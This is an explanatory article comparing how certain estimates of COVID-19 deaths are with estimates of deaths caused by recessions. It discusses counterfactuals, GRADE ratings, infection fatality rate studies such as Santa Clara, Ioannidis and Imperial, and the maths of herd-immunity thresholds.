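# How certain are estimates of epidemic deaths, compared with evidence on deaths caused by recessions?

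## Epidemic deaths and recession deaths: the question and its terms

Epidemic deaths are those caused by an infectious disease, and recession deaths are those that occur because an economy has shrunk, usually from ordinary causes such as suicide or heart disease. Epidemiologists estimate past and future epidemic deaths from data on infection and its outcome, while economists estimate recession deaths from past records of unemployment, income and mortality. In 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies to slow COVID-19, and some politicians and academics argued that the closures would kill more people than the virus.

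### The argument of March and April 2020

On 23 March 2020, President Donald Trump told reporters that terrible economies bring suicide and death, and that these deaths "definitely would be in far greater numbers" than the virus deaths then under discussion, according to the White House transcript. The next day, he said the country would "lose more people by putting a country into a massive recession", according to a Reuters story that Ynetnews ran as *Trump says virus restrictions will lead to thousands of deaths* (2020). Within days, Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol University, made an academic version of the claim. He argued that if GDP fell by more than 6.4%, the recession would take more years of life than beating the virus would save, as Energy Live News reported on 2 April in *An economic crash could cost more lives than the coronavirus* (2020). Thomas had released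 the paper before peer review, as The Week noted in *Why economic crash could cost more lives than coronavirus*.

Suicide researchers at the University of Bristol answered Trump in *Projected deaths due to Covid-19 will far exceed suicides* (2020). They compared 2.2 million projected American deaths from an unchecked epidemic, a figure from Imperial College London's Report 9, with about 4,750 suicides that earlier research had attributed to the recession of 2007–2010. The ratio is nearly 500 to one, but the comparison is lopsided because the virus figure assumes that nobody responds to the epidemic and the recession figure counts only suicides. The economist Angus Deaton challenged the wider claim about recession deaths on 13 April, in a Princeton webinar hosted by Brunnermeier (2020). Deaton agreed that suicides rise in recessions, but said they make up only 2 percent of all deaths. He expected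 total mortality to fall, as many studies had found for earlier downturns (economists call this pattern procyclical mortality).

Trump, Thomas and the Bristol group were arguing about which toll was larger. Till von Wachter, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was more concerned with how certain each toll was. He estimated from past data that a rise in American unemployment from 3.5 to 6 percent would lead to the loss of 5.4 million years of life, most of them long after the recession had ended. But he told Frazee (2020), in *How the coronavirus' economic toll could also affect public health*, that the choice was between "a very likely number of deaths in the short run" and "uncertain death in the long run". His point was that comparing the sizes of the two tolls means little until someone has worked out how much the confidence in each differs.

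### Two numbers that nobody can count directly

Both death tolls are differences between what happened and a counterfactual, a course of events that did not occur. Suppose A is the number of deaths in a year with the virus and government restrictions, B the number with the virus but no restrictions, and C the number with neither. Registrars count A. The pandemic and everything that came with it caused A − C deaths. The restrictions caused A − B deaths, or prevented deaths if the result is negative. Estimating deaths from the recession requires a third counterfactual, a year with the same virus and restrictions but with jobs and incomes intact.

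Statisticians can estimate C fairly well, because earlier years had no virus and no restrictions. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected from those years. For example, if a country usually records 10,000 deaths in the second week of April and this year records 15,000, the excess is 5,000. The figure includes people whom the virus killed without a diagnosis and people who died because they avoided hospital, while the fall in road deaths lowers it. Statisticians can't estimate B from earlier years, because none of them had this virus. They may use countries with looser rules as a substitute, but those countries differ in other ways too.

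The phrase "excess deaths" has a second meaning, which can be confusing. In July 2020, four British government bodies, including the health department and the national statistics office, used it in a joint paper, *Direct and Indirect Impacts of COVID-19 on Excess Deaths and Morbidity*, to mean deaths due to the pandemic that would not otherwise have occurred within one year. By that definition, 25,000 of the 32,000 COVID-19 deaths registered in England between 21 March and 1 May were "excess", while the other 7,000 people would have died within the year anyway.

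Researchers can check estimates of epidemic deaths against death certificates, though imperfectly, because a doctor must decide whether a patient died of the virus or merely with it. They cannot check estimates of recession deaths this way, because no certificate lists a recession as the cause of death. If a man loses his job at 52 and has a fatal heart attack at 58, his death is recorded as a heart attack. Only a statistical comparison of many such men with others who kept their jobs can show that some of them died early.

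"Deaths caused by lockdown" usually combines three things. The first is deaths from the downturn itself, through lost work and income. The second is deaths from disrupted medical care, such as cancers found late or untreated heart attacks, which can happen without a recession. The third is the effects of distancing on daily life, such as cleaner air and less exercise. The July 2020 paper treats the three separately. It attributes about 6,000 deaths in March and April to changes in emergency care, and notes that patients may have stayed away out of fear as well as because they believed they should stay at home.

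The third element, which overlaps with the other two, is deaths that voluntary caution would have caused anyway. Frightened people stop going to restaurants and hospitals whether or not a government tells them to. An essay in Prospect, written on 23 March 2020, attributed the slump to "the policy response" rather than the pandemic itself, though its author later granted that taking chances with the virus might also have had serious economic consequences. It is very hard to establish how much of the damage would have occurred without orders. The December 2020 update of *Direct and Indirect Impacts* says the British government had "no established way" of determining this, so it gives no figure for how recession deaths would have differed without restrictions. It does model virus deaths without restrictions, assuming that people change their behaviour only once hospitals are overwhelmed. If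 people would have reacted sooner, that assumption makes the restrictions look more effective than they were.

### The two formulas and what can go wrong in them

At its barest, an epidemic toll is a product of three numbers:

epidemic deaths = population × share infected × IFR

The infection fatality rate (IFR) is the share of infected people, diagnosed or not, who die of the infection. The share of the population that becomes infected depends heavily on the basic reproduction number (R0), which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody changes behaviour. With an R0 of 2.4, the value used in the British projections that the University of Bristol group cites, ten early cases infect 24 people on average.

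A recession toll has an even shorter formula:

recession deaths = size of downturn × deaths per unit of downturn

The unit may be a percentage point of unemployment, a percentage point of GDP or a sum of lost income, and a figure for one unit cannot be used for another. The formula also needs a time limit. The July 2020 British paper assumes that the recession reduces deaths in its first year and increases them in later years, so whether the total shows fewer or more deaths depends on when the counting stops.

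An estimate of an epidemic's death toll may be badly wrong in size, but it cannot be negative, because neither the share infected nor the IFR can fall below zero. Deaths per unit of downturn can be positive or negative, and a negative value would mean that the recession saved lives. In both formulas, proportional errors multiply. If the share infected could be off by a factor of two and the IFR by a factor of three, the toll could be off by a factor of six.

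Modellers distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. One of these, parametric uncertainty, is doubt about a model's input values. The journalist Michael Blastland, whom the Prospect essay cites, illustrated it with two invented diseases. If each case infects two others every seven days, infections reach about 2,000 after ten weeks. If each case infects three others every five days, infections head towards 10 million in the same period, because they triple fourteen times while those of the first disease double ten times. In the first weeks of a new virus, researchers may be unable to tell two such sets of inputs apart.

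Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model. The recession formula assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the depth of the downturn, but the Economics Observatory points out in *What are the effects of recessions on health?* that a downturn twice as deep may cause more or fewer than twice as many deaths. Better data on mild recessions would not settle this. Scenario uncertainty is doubt about the conditions assumed when running the model. For instance, the British paper of December 2020 did not explicitly account for a more transmissible variant that scientists identified that month.

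A scenario is an estimate of what would happen if stated assumptions held, without a claim that they will. The July 2020 British paper assumed that COVID-19 deaths would stay at 900 a week from late June until the following March, and stated that this was not a forecast. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen. Deaton's slides quote one from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, of 61,545 American deaths, with a range of 30,000 to 160,000. Even that forecast assumed that social distancing would stay in place, and most published figures from 2020 fall somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. Winter deaths far above 900 a week do not refute the July scenario, but American deaths above 160,000 with distancing still in place would count against the forecast.

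### What certainty means, and five tests of it

Medicine has a standard system for rating how far to trust a body of evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which a working group has maintained since 2000. *Developing WHO guidelines* lists its levels as high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then mark it down for bias in the studies, imprecision, inconsistency between results, indirectness (the studies concern a different population or situation) and unpublished studies missing from the evidence. They may mark it up, for example where the effect is very large or grows with the dose. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, which rates evidence on treatments for jaw pain, describes very low as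 meaning that the truth is "likely to be substantially different" from the estimate.

The group took some time to define what its rating measures. According to *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, in 2017 the group defined certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. The certainty of an estimate therefore depends on which threshold or range is chosen. A person may be sure that an effect is above zero but have little idea how far above. Trump's claim needs a much higher threshold than zero, since it requires the recession toll to exceed the virus toll.

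Estimates of epidemic deaths and recession deaths both come from models, not trials. In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues extend the GRADE system for rating certainty of evidence to models, including ones as simple as the product of two numbers. They ask raters to judge the credibility of the model separately from the certainty of each input. The inputs together can rate no higher than the least certain one to which the result is sensitive. An epidemic toll based on an exact census is therefore still uncertain if the infection fatality rate is in doubt. The guidance is still an outline, and Brozek and colleagues write that methods for pooling judgements across several models "remain to be developed".

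GRADE is also rather coarse for this comparison, because two bodies of evidence can both rate "low" and still differ substantially. Five narrower tests allow a finer comparison: whether estimates agree on direction, how wide their range is, whether different methods agree, how well estimates have matched outcomes, and how well the evidence applies to an unprecedented event. Most of these tests are close to GRADE's own reasons for lowering a rating.

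Agreement on direction is the least demanding test. An estimate passes if competent studies agree on whether the epidemic or the recession adds deaths, and over what period. The width of the range corresponds to GRADE's imprecision. The fair measure is the ratio of the highest credible estimate to the lowest, since a gap of 50,000 deaths is small for a toll of two million and very large for a toll of 10,000. If the range runs from lives saved to lives lost, the ratio is meaningless, and the estimate has already failed the test of direction.

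A finding has better support when methods that could go wrong for different reasons agree on it than when several papers reach it by the same method. Brozek and colleagues warn against counting one model several times just because different teams have run it with different inputs. In recession research, one method follows individual workers who lose their jobs, and another compares the death rates of whole populations in good and bad economic years. Under GRADE, an important difference between their results lowers the rating if nobody can explain it.

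Success against outcomes is how well an estimate matches later events. GRADE includes this in a model's credibility, under validation, but it should be assessed separately, because an estimate can look precise and have wide agreement and still be wrong. Forecasts can be checked directly. Scenarios can be checked only where their assumptions came true, and an estimate of deaths spread over forty years can barely be checked at all.

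Whether evidence applies to an unprecedented event is a harder case of what GRADE calls indirectness. A new virus still spreads by contagion, so much of the arithmetic carries over from older diseases. For recessions, the Economics Observatory advises considering each mechanism in turn, because none of the downturns that economists had studied came with a pandemic or a lockdown. Deaton, as Brunnermeier's guest, did this with one of his own explanations for falling mortality. In a boom, low-paid workers leave care homes for better wages elsewhere, and in an ordinary recession the homes find staff more easily. But in April 2020, Deaton acknowledged, those workers might not be keen to go back.

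## The infection fatality rate and how it is measured

In the first weeks of an epidemic, nobody knows how many people have caught the disease. Doctors know how many patients have tested positive and how many of those patients have died, and dividing the second number by the first gives the case fatality rate. The infection fatality rate (IFR) is the number of deaths divided by all infections, including the mild ones that no doctor saw. If doctors diagnose one infection in five but record every death, the case fatality rate is five times the IFR.

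Early case fatality rates for COVID-19 varied widely. In *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19 Calculated by Using a Lag Time*, Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020) used figures for 5 March 2020 to calculate rates of 3.5% for China, 0.8% for China without Hubei (the province where the outbreak began), 4.2% for 82 other countries and territories, and 0.6% for a cruise ship. Much of this variation came from who got tested. Wilson and colleagues suspected that the lower figures were nearer the truth, but advised considering a twelvefold range, from 0.25% to 3.0%.

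### From cases to infections in China

Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, estimated the IFR from Chinese data without any antibody surveys. By 11 February 2020, China had reported 1,023 deaths among 44,672 laboratory-confirmed cases, or 2.29%. This ratio omits later deaths among those cases, which biases it downward, because patients who died did so an average of 17.8 days after their first symptoms. It is also biased upward because the overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan mostly found people who were seriously ill.

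Verity and colleagues adjusted for deaths still to come and added patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test. This gave a case fatality rate of 3.67%, which they still called crude. To estimate how many cases China had missed, they assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus, and that outside Wuhan doctors had found every case among people in their fifties, the age group with the most known cases per person. They attributed lower case rates at other ages to missed cases, which brought the case fatality rate down to 1.38%.

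Estimating the IFR also required an estimate of how many infections had gone undetected. The evidence came from six flights that took foreign residents out of Wuhan around the end of January. Six of the 689 passengers tested positive, or 0.87%, which in a city of 11 million would mean about 96,000 people infected at that time. The resulting IFR was 0.66%, with an interval of 0.39% to 1.33%. This estimate depends heavily on the six positive tests, and a seventh would have lowered it noticeably. Imperial College London's Report 9 used an IFR of 0.9%.

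Verity and colleagues checked the result against the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which the Japanese authorities tested everyone. Given the passengers' ages, the model predicted that 2.8% of those infected would have died by 25 March. That was twice the observed figure of 1.4% (ten of 712) and just outside its interval of 0.7% to 2.6%. Verity and colleagues suggested that the tests on evacuees may have missed some mild infections, or that the ship's passengers had better medical care than most people.

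### Counting infections with blood tests

Antibody surveys gave researchers a more direct way to count infections. Most people develop detectable antibodies within about two weeks of infection, and these usually last for months. Researchers take blood from a sample of the population, find the share with antibodies (the seroprevalence), correct it for errors in the test, and multiply by the population to get the number of people infected so far. Then they divide:

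IFR = deaths ÷ (population × corrected seroprevalence)

The correction depends on two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the share of previously infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of never-infected people who test negative. The usual correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, is:

corrected seroprevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

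Suppose a county of two million people has had 100 COVID-19 deaths, and 1.5% of a sample test positive. If the test's sensitivity is 80%, the IFR depends on specificity as follows.

| Specificity | False positives per 10,000 uninfected people | Corrected seroprevalence | Infections in the county | IFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.88% | 37,500 | 0.27% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 1.26% | 25,200 | 0.40% |
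| 99.0% | 100 | 0.63% | 12,700 | 0.79% |
| 98.5% | 150 | 0% | 0 | none can be calculated |

At a specificity of 98.5%, false positives alone would produce 150 positive results per 10,000 people, as many as the survey found. The data would then be consistent with almost nobody in the county having had the virus, so they would put no useful upper limit on the IFR. The problem mostly disappears when the virus is common. If 20% of the sample had tested positive, lowering the assumed specificity from 99.5% to 98.5% would only reduce the corrected seroprevalence from 24.5% to 23.6%.

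A laboratory may not know which row of the table applies to its test. To measure specificity, it runs the test on blood known to contain no antibodies to the virus, such as samples taken before the pandemic. Brazeau, Verity and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* that a test with a true specificity of 98.5% has more than a 20% chance of correctly giving a negative result on all of 100 such samples. The laboratory would then report a specificity of 100%.

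### The Santa Clara survey

A survey in Santa Clara County, California, had this difficulty. On 2 and 3 April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,300 residents recruited through Facebook advertisements. Ioannidis (2020) reports in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* that 1.5% tested positive and that adjustment raised this to 2.6%, or about 51,000 infections. With 94 deaths by 22 April, the IFR was 0.18%.

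The estimate rose despite the correction for false positives, mainly because the team also weighted the sample, counting some participants more heavily so that it resembled the county. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports the revised figures that the team published after a good deal of criticism. Seroprevalence was 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%) when corrected for test errors alone, and 2.8% (1.3% to 4.7%) when also weighted. With the same 94 deaths, these figures imply IFRs of 0.41% and 0.17%, respectively.

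Other statisticians reanalysed the data and found even wider ranges. One group estimated that between 0% and 2.1% of people had been infected, which implies an IFR of at least 0.23%. That group put the test's specificity at 99.5%, with an interval of 98.8% to 99.8%. If the specificity was 98.8%, about four in five positive results would have been false.

Better test data cannot correct for how the participants were chosen. People who had recently been ill may have been keener to answer the advertisement, which would make the virus look more common than it was. Ioannidis notes that volunteers may also be healthier than average, which would have the opposite effect. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports far lower rates in two other samples from the San Francisco Bay Area in early April, with one in 1,000 blood donors and one in 387 hospital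 patients testing positive. Neither group represents the general public, and donors have to be well, but the low rates are a reason to doubt that 2.8% of the county had already had the virus. The Santa Clara survey neither establishes nor rules out an IFR of 0.17%.

### Fading antibodies and late deaths

*German federal-state-wide seroprevalence study of 1st SARS-CoV-2 pandemic wave* (Lohse, Sternjakob-Marthaler and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of test can affect the estimated IFR. Between July and October 2020, researchers took blood from 2,940 adults in Saarland, a small German state, and ran every sample through three commercial tests. The Roche test found 27 positives, the Euroimmun test 28 and the Abbott test 33. After correction, the estimated IFR among adults was 2.09% with the Roche test, 6.66% with Euroimmun and 3.32% with Abbott.

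The Roche and Euroimmun counts differ by one person, but the IFRs differ by a factor of three because the tests' specificities were different, at 100% for Roche and 99.3% for Euroimmun. Infections were so rare that correcting for false positives removed most of the Euroimmun positives. The resulting IFR of 6.66% is impossible, because it exceeds the state's case fatality rate of 5.62%.

Lohse and colleagues relied on the Roche test, partly because it keeps detecting antibodies for longer. They followed 30 people who had recovered from mild infections. By the last blood sample, the Abbott test no longer detected antibodies in 15 of them and the Euroimmun test no longer detected them in seven, while the Roche test still detected them in all 30. When antibodies fade, tests miss some past infections but the count of deaths doesn't change, so the estimated IFR is too high.

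Timing can also make the estimated fatality rate too low. Deaths occur about 20 days after infection on average, later than antibodies appear, so a survey in a growing epidemic includes some infected people who will die but have not died yet. Researchers therefore count deaths up to a date after the survey. Ioannidis used one week after the survey's midpoint.

Brazeau and colleagues tested these effects on simulated epidemics with a known IFR. Simple division underestimated the IFR while infections were rising and overestimated it once antibodies had begun to fade. They then built a model that allows for both effects and applied it to ten real surveys from the first wave. Fading mattered little that early. Even when they assumed that antibodies faded fast, none of the ten estimates fell by more than about a tenth.

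### The main estimates and the Ioannidis dispute

Researchers who pooled many studies still reached quite different infection fatality rates. In July 2020, Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone combined the published estimates and got 0.68%, with an interval of 0.53% to 0.82%. In October, Ioannidis, of Stanford University, published a median of 0.27%, or 0.23% after a further correction. The same month, Brazeau's group at Imperial College London estimated 1.15% for a typical high-income country and 0.23% for a typical low-income one, as van Elsland reported in *COVID-19 deaths*. The two 0.23% figures match by coincidence, since Ioannidis's is the median across places of every kind, including many rich ones, and Imperial's is for a young population.

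Ioannidis looked for every general-population survey with at least 500 blood samples up to 9 September 2020. He found 82 usable estimates, merged those from the same country or American state, and took the median fatality rate across the resulting 51 locations. He also corrected for surveys that tested for only some of the three main types of antibody. He assumed that a survey missed a tenth of infections for each type it didn't test for, but acknowledged that the exact size of this effect was uncertain. For people under 70, his median was 0.05%.

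Ioannidis used a median because the IFRs varied so much between places that he thought a pooled average would be misleading. Researchers had also concentrated on places with many deaths, so an average of all studies would count the worst-hit places several times over. Those places had higher IFRs in his data. The median was 0.57% where COVID-19 had killed more than 500 people per million and 0.09% where it had killed fewer than the global average of 118 per million. He also argued that random sampling, although stronger in principle, misses vulnerable people who are hard to reach.

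Some writers thought that even his figure was too high. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an opinion article, argues that surveys miss prisoners and homeless people, who catch the virus more often, and that many people lose their antibodies before anyone tests them. It also cites a World Health Organization estimate that a tenth of the world's population had been infected by the autumn of 2020. Dividing the 1.16 million reported deaths by that number of infections gives an IFR of about 0.15%, assuming that every COVID-19 death was reported.

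Brazeau and colleagues argued for strict selection of surveys and kept ten of the 175 studies they screened. They excluded, for example, samples of people attending clinics, who were more likely than others to have been exposed to the virus. Including them would make infections look too common and the IFR too low. They wrote, "Including a larger number of studies does not make a better meta-analysis". They acknowledged that their own selection was imperfect, since four of the ten surveys used blood donors and the one in New York State recruited shoppers at grocery stores.

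Comparing the nine places that appear in both analyses helps locate the disagreement. The figures exclude Ioannidis's correction for antibody types that were not tested for and Brazeau and colleagues' adjustment for fading antibodies. In some places the two analyses used different surveys or different rounds of the same survey.

| Place | Ioannidis | Brazeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1.15% | 1.14% |
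| England | 1.16% | 1.18% |
| Zurich | 0.51% | 0.52% |
| Geneva | 0.45% | 0.49% |
| Netherlands | 0.68% | 0.62% |
| New York State | 0.68% | 0.78% |
| Sweden | 0.71% | 1.02% |
| Denmark | 0.34% | 0.54% |
| Brazil | 0.30% | 1.03% |

In six of the nine places, the two analyses' estimates are within about 15% of each other. Brazeau and colleagues considered their own estimates for Denmark and Sweden highly uncertain because of test errors. For Brazil, Ioannidis used the median of the cities surveyed, while Brazeau and colleagues used national deaths. Across the nine places, his median is 0.68% and theirs is 0.78%, so most of the gap between 0.27% and 1.15% comes from the other places on Ioannidis's list and how he handled them.

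Some of those entries are weak. One survey found antibodies in 25.9% of people connected with a high school that had had an outbreak in Oise, in northern France. Ioannidis applied that share to all six million people in the surrounding region, which gave 1.5 million infections and an IFR of 0.06%. He warned that the French school surveys probably gave too low a figure, but kept them in.

Undercounted deaths are a bigger problem in poorer countries. For Kenya he divided 64 reported deaths by 2.8 million estimated infections, which rounds to an IFR of 0.00%. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), published in *The Lancet*, replaced reported deaths with an estimate based on excess deaths and put Kenya's IFR at 0.12% in July 2020, more than 50 times as high. That estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.05% to 0.26%, but an IFR of practically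 zero is not credible for a virus that was killing people elsewhere.

Using a median also affects the estimate. If three towns have equal numbers of infections and IFRs of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9%, the median is 0.2%, but deaths across all three towns come to 0.4% of infections. The median is suitable for describing what a typical place experienced, but predicting total deaths requires the average over infections, and Ioannidis's median will usually be too low for that. He is right, though, that averaging the available studies doesn't give the right number either.

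The Imperial approach also has a weakness. *Inferring the COVID-19 infection fatality rate in the community-dwelling population*, a statistical paper on the same problem, notes that the Imperial model relies on numerous detailed assumptions. None of the ten surveys came from a low-income country, so the figure of 0.23% for such countries depends on the assumption that an infected person of a given age is as likely to die there as in Europe or New York. On balance, 0.27% is a poor guide to the IFR in a rich country with many old people, as Ioannidis's own figures for Spain and England show. Both sides had much less evidence for poor countries.

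### What changes when age is held fixed

The risk of dying from COVID-19 doubles about every eight years of age. The *Lancet* analysis, which drew on more than 2,000 surveys, put the IFR at 0.06% at age 30, 1.0% at 60 and 20% at 90. The lowest risk, 0.002%, was at age seven. A country's overall IFR therefore depends heavily on the share of its people who are old.

Much of the disagreement between estimates disappears when researchers compare people of the same age. The table compares the estimates by Verity and colleagues with two later sets. The Verity estimates cover ten-year age bands centred roughly on the age shown, while those by Brazeau and colleagues cover five-year bands starting at that age.

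| Age | Verity and colleagues | Brazeau and colleagues | *Lancet* analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 45 | 0.16% | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| 55 | 0.60% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 65 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 75 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |

At each of these ages the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest. Levin and colleagues, who pooled antibody surveys by age in December 2020, estimated 8.4% at age 80, compared with 8.0% in the *Lancet* analysis. The pooled estimates share some of their surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But Verity and colleagues used no antibody surveys, relying instead on Chinese case records and data from evacuation flights. Methods with different weaknesses therefore gave similar estimates, the earliest of which was available in the spring of 2020.

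Age also explains most of the differences between countries. In the *Lancet* analysis, IFRs for 190 countries in April 2020 ranged from 0.08% to 2.7%, more than a thirtyfold difference. Portugal's was the highest, and Nigeria's was near the bottom at 0.11%. Adjusting every country to the same mix of ages narrowed the range to between 0.17% and 1.16%, about sevenfold. The adjustment lowered Japan's IFR for July from 1.75% to 0.54% and raised Peru's from 0.84% to 0.91%, the highest adjusted figure that month. Only 53 countries had supplied surveys of all ages, so many national figures are predictions from a model.

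### Differences that remain

A sevenfold range is still wide, and some of it comes from how the IFR is measured. For Greece, the *Lancet* analysis gives an IFR of 1.4% at the start of January 2021, with an interval of 0.95% to 2.0%. *SARS-CoV-2 Sero-Surveillance in Greece*, which used nearly 56,000 leftover blood samples, gives 0.45% up to December 2020, with an interval of 0.38% to 0.55%. The two intervals do not overlap, although the country and its age structure are the same. Such intervals cover the errors that researchers include in their models, but can miss other errors.

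Care homes account for another part of the variation in IFR estimates. Their residents made up less than 1% of the population in high-income countries but 30% to 70% of COVID-19 deaths in the first wave, according to *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 in community-dwelling elderly populations* (Axfors and Ioannidis, 2022). Antibody surveys rarely include these residents. If the virus spread faster inside care homes than outside, an IFR that counts residents' deaths but estimates their infections from the rest of the population will be too high.

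Axfors and Ioannidis removed care-home residents from the counts of both deaths and infections. Among people over 70, this lowered the IFR from 7.9% to 2.0% in Ontario and from 16.7% to 9.7% in England. Across 11 high-income countries, the median for older people living in the community was 2.9%, but estimates still ranged from 1.8% to 9.7%. Predictions of an epidemic's total deaths should include care homes, because their residents die too. A country that keeps the virus out of care homes will have a lower IFR than one that doesn't, even if similar people face the same risk once infected.

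Income also seems to matter, at least below retirement age. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, estimated an IFR of 0.52% for New Yorkers aged 45 to 64 in the spring of 2020, higher than in England, Belgium, Sweden or Switzerland. Across the few populations they compared, the IFR was lower where incomes were higher among people under 65, but they found no such pattern among older people. With so few populations, the pattern could have other causes, such as differences in obesity or diabetes.

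Their New York figures also show how much the IFR depends on the definition of a COVID-19 death. The city had nearly 16,000 confirmed deaths and about 4,500 probable ones, and including the probable deaths raised the IFR among adults by between 22% and 36%. Death counts can also be too high, because some include patients who died with the virus but not from it, as Pezzullo (2022) notes in *Sources of bias in COVID-19 infection fatality rate estimation*.

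The IFR also changed over time. In the *Lancet* analysis, the median country's IFR fell from 0.466% in mid-April 2020 to 0.314% on 1 January 2021, before vaccines could have had much effect. The model allowed the IFR to fall or stay level but never rise, so its result is not independent evidence of a decline. Better evidence is that doctors learned to treat severe cases with dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and that a separate study cited by Brazeau and colleagues found that the British IFR roughly halved by the end of 2020. Brazeau and colleagues add that the IFR could also rise, for example when hospitals run out of room.

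## The herd-immunity threshold and how many people are infected

To turn an infection fatality rate (IFR) into a death toll, modellers also need to know how many people will catch the disease. An epidemic that nobody tries to stop slows down by itself, because infected people increasingly meet others who are already immune. The simplest theory of this process gives both the herd-immunity threshold, which is the share of people who must be immune before the epidemic starts to shrink, and the final size, which is the share who have caught the disease by the time it ends. It is easy to mistake the threshold for the final size, and for COVID-19 in early 2020 this would lower the estimated death toll by about a third.

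### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that the basic reproduction number (R0) is 2.4. If half the population is immune and people meet at random, each case infects 1.2 others instead of 2.4. The epidemic is still growing, but more slowly. If the immune share is v, each case infects R0 × (1 − v) others, and the epidemic shrinks once that number is below one:

R0 × (1 − v) < 1, which means v > 1 − 1/R0

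The herd-immunity threshold is 1 − 1/R0, or about 58% when R0 is 2.4. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) explain in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* that this definition comes from models of vaccination, where it gives the share of people who must be vaccinated if they are chosen at random. If a vaccine prevents only 80% of infections, the required share is 58% divided by 0.8, or about 73%.

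A vaccination campaign can bring a population to the threshold before the virus arrives, so that no large outbreak can start. Without a vaccine, a population reaches the threshold in the middle of an epidemic, when the number of infectious people peaks.

### Why infections continue past the threshold

The standard model, which dates back to Kermack and McKendrick's work in 1927, moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered. Infections peak when the population crosses the herd-immunity threshold, where the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0. With an R0 of 2.4, 58% of people have caught the virus by then, including the 22% who are infectious at that time. Each new case then infects fewer than one other person on average, but there are so many cases that about another 30% of the population catch the virus before the epidemic ends. Epidemiologists call this the overshoot.

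The final size, z, follows from a simple argument, which Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) set out in words in an earlier preprint, *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower*. By the end of the epidemic, a share z of the population has been infectious, and each of those people had R0 contacts close enough to pass on the virus. The average person was therefore on the receiving end of R0 × z such contacts. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none at all is exp(−R0·z), where exp is the exponential function. The people who received none are the ones who escaped infection, so

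z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Ordinary rearranging can't solve this equation because z appears on both sides, but trial and error can. For an R0 of 2.4, if z is 0.88, then exp(−2.4z) is exp(−2.11), or 0.12. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.88, which matches the guess, so the final size is 88%.

| R0 | Threshold | Final size | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25% |
| 2.15 | 53% | 83% | 30% |
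| 2.4 | 58% | 88% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 19% |

Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* that the overshoot in this model can never exceed 29.84% of the population. The overshoot is 1/R0 − S, where S is the share still susceptible at the end. The final-size equation gives R0 in terms of S, so the overshoot depends on S alone, and its maximum, at S = 0.166, can be found with calculus. That corresponds to an R0 of about 2.15, with five out of six people infected. A more contagious virus infects more people in total, but most of them before the peak, so few are infected afterwards. The overshoot for the original strain of COVID-19 was close to the maximum.

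In a country of ten million people with an IFR of 1%, multiplying the threshold by the IFR gives 58,000 deaths when R0 is 2.4. Multiplying the final size by the IFR gives 88,000. The shortfall is proportionally larger for less contagious diseases, at 43% for an R0 of 1.5. More detailed models also put deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic well above the threshold figure. Imperial College London's Report 9, for instance, projected that 81% of people would be infected.

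The threshold does give the right toll if a government manages the epidemic perfectly, with restrictions that let infections dwindle to nothing just as the population reaches herd immunity. This is hard to do. Britton and colleagues simulated restrictions of different strengths, all imposed on 15 March and lifted on 30 June. The most severe restrictions led to more infections in total than the moderate ones, because they left so many people susceptible that a large second wave followed and overshot the threshold. Lifting the restrictions gradually over three months removed most of that wave.

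### People who differ in contacts and susceptibility

Both formulas assume that everyone is equally likely to catch the virus and to pass it on. But someone who works in a crowded bar will probably catch it earlier, and infect more people, than someone who works alone. An epidemic therefore immunises the people with the most contacts first, which slows it more than vaccinating the same number of people at random would.

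Britton and colleagues modelled a population with six age groups, using contact rates from a survey. Within each age group, they gave a quarter of people twice the normal number of contacts and another quarter half the normal number. With an R0 of 2.5, these differences lowered the herd-immunity threshold from 60% to 43%. Age differences alone lowered it to 56%, and differences in activity alone lowered it to 46%. At the 43% threshold, 78% of the most active teenagers had caught the virus, compared with 15% of the least active people over 60. If infections were distributed this way, deaths would drop by even more than infections, because COVID-19 is much more dangerous for older people.

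Britton and colleagues chose the activity groups arbitrarily and called 43% an illustration, not a best estimate. Britton told Quanta Magazine that he suspected the true figure was a little lower, because the model left out other differences between people (*The Tricky Math of Herd Immunity for COVID-19*, 2020).

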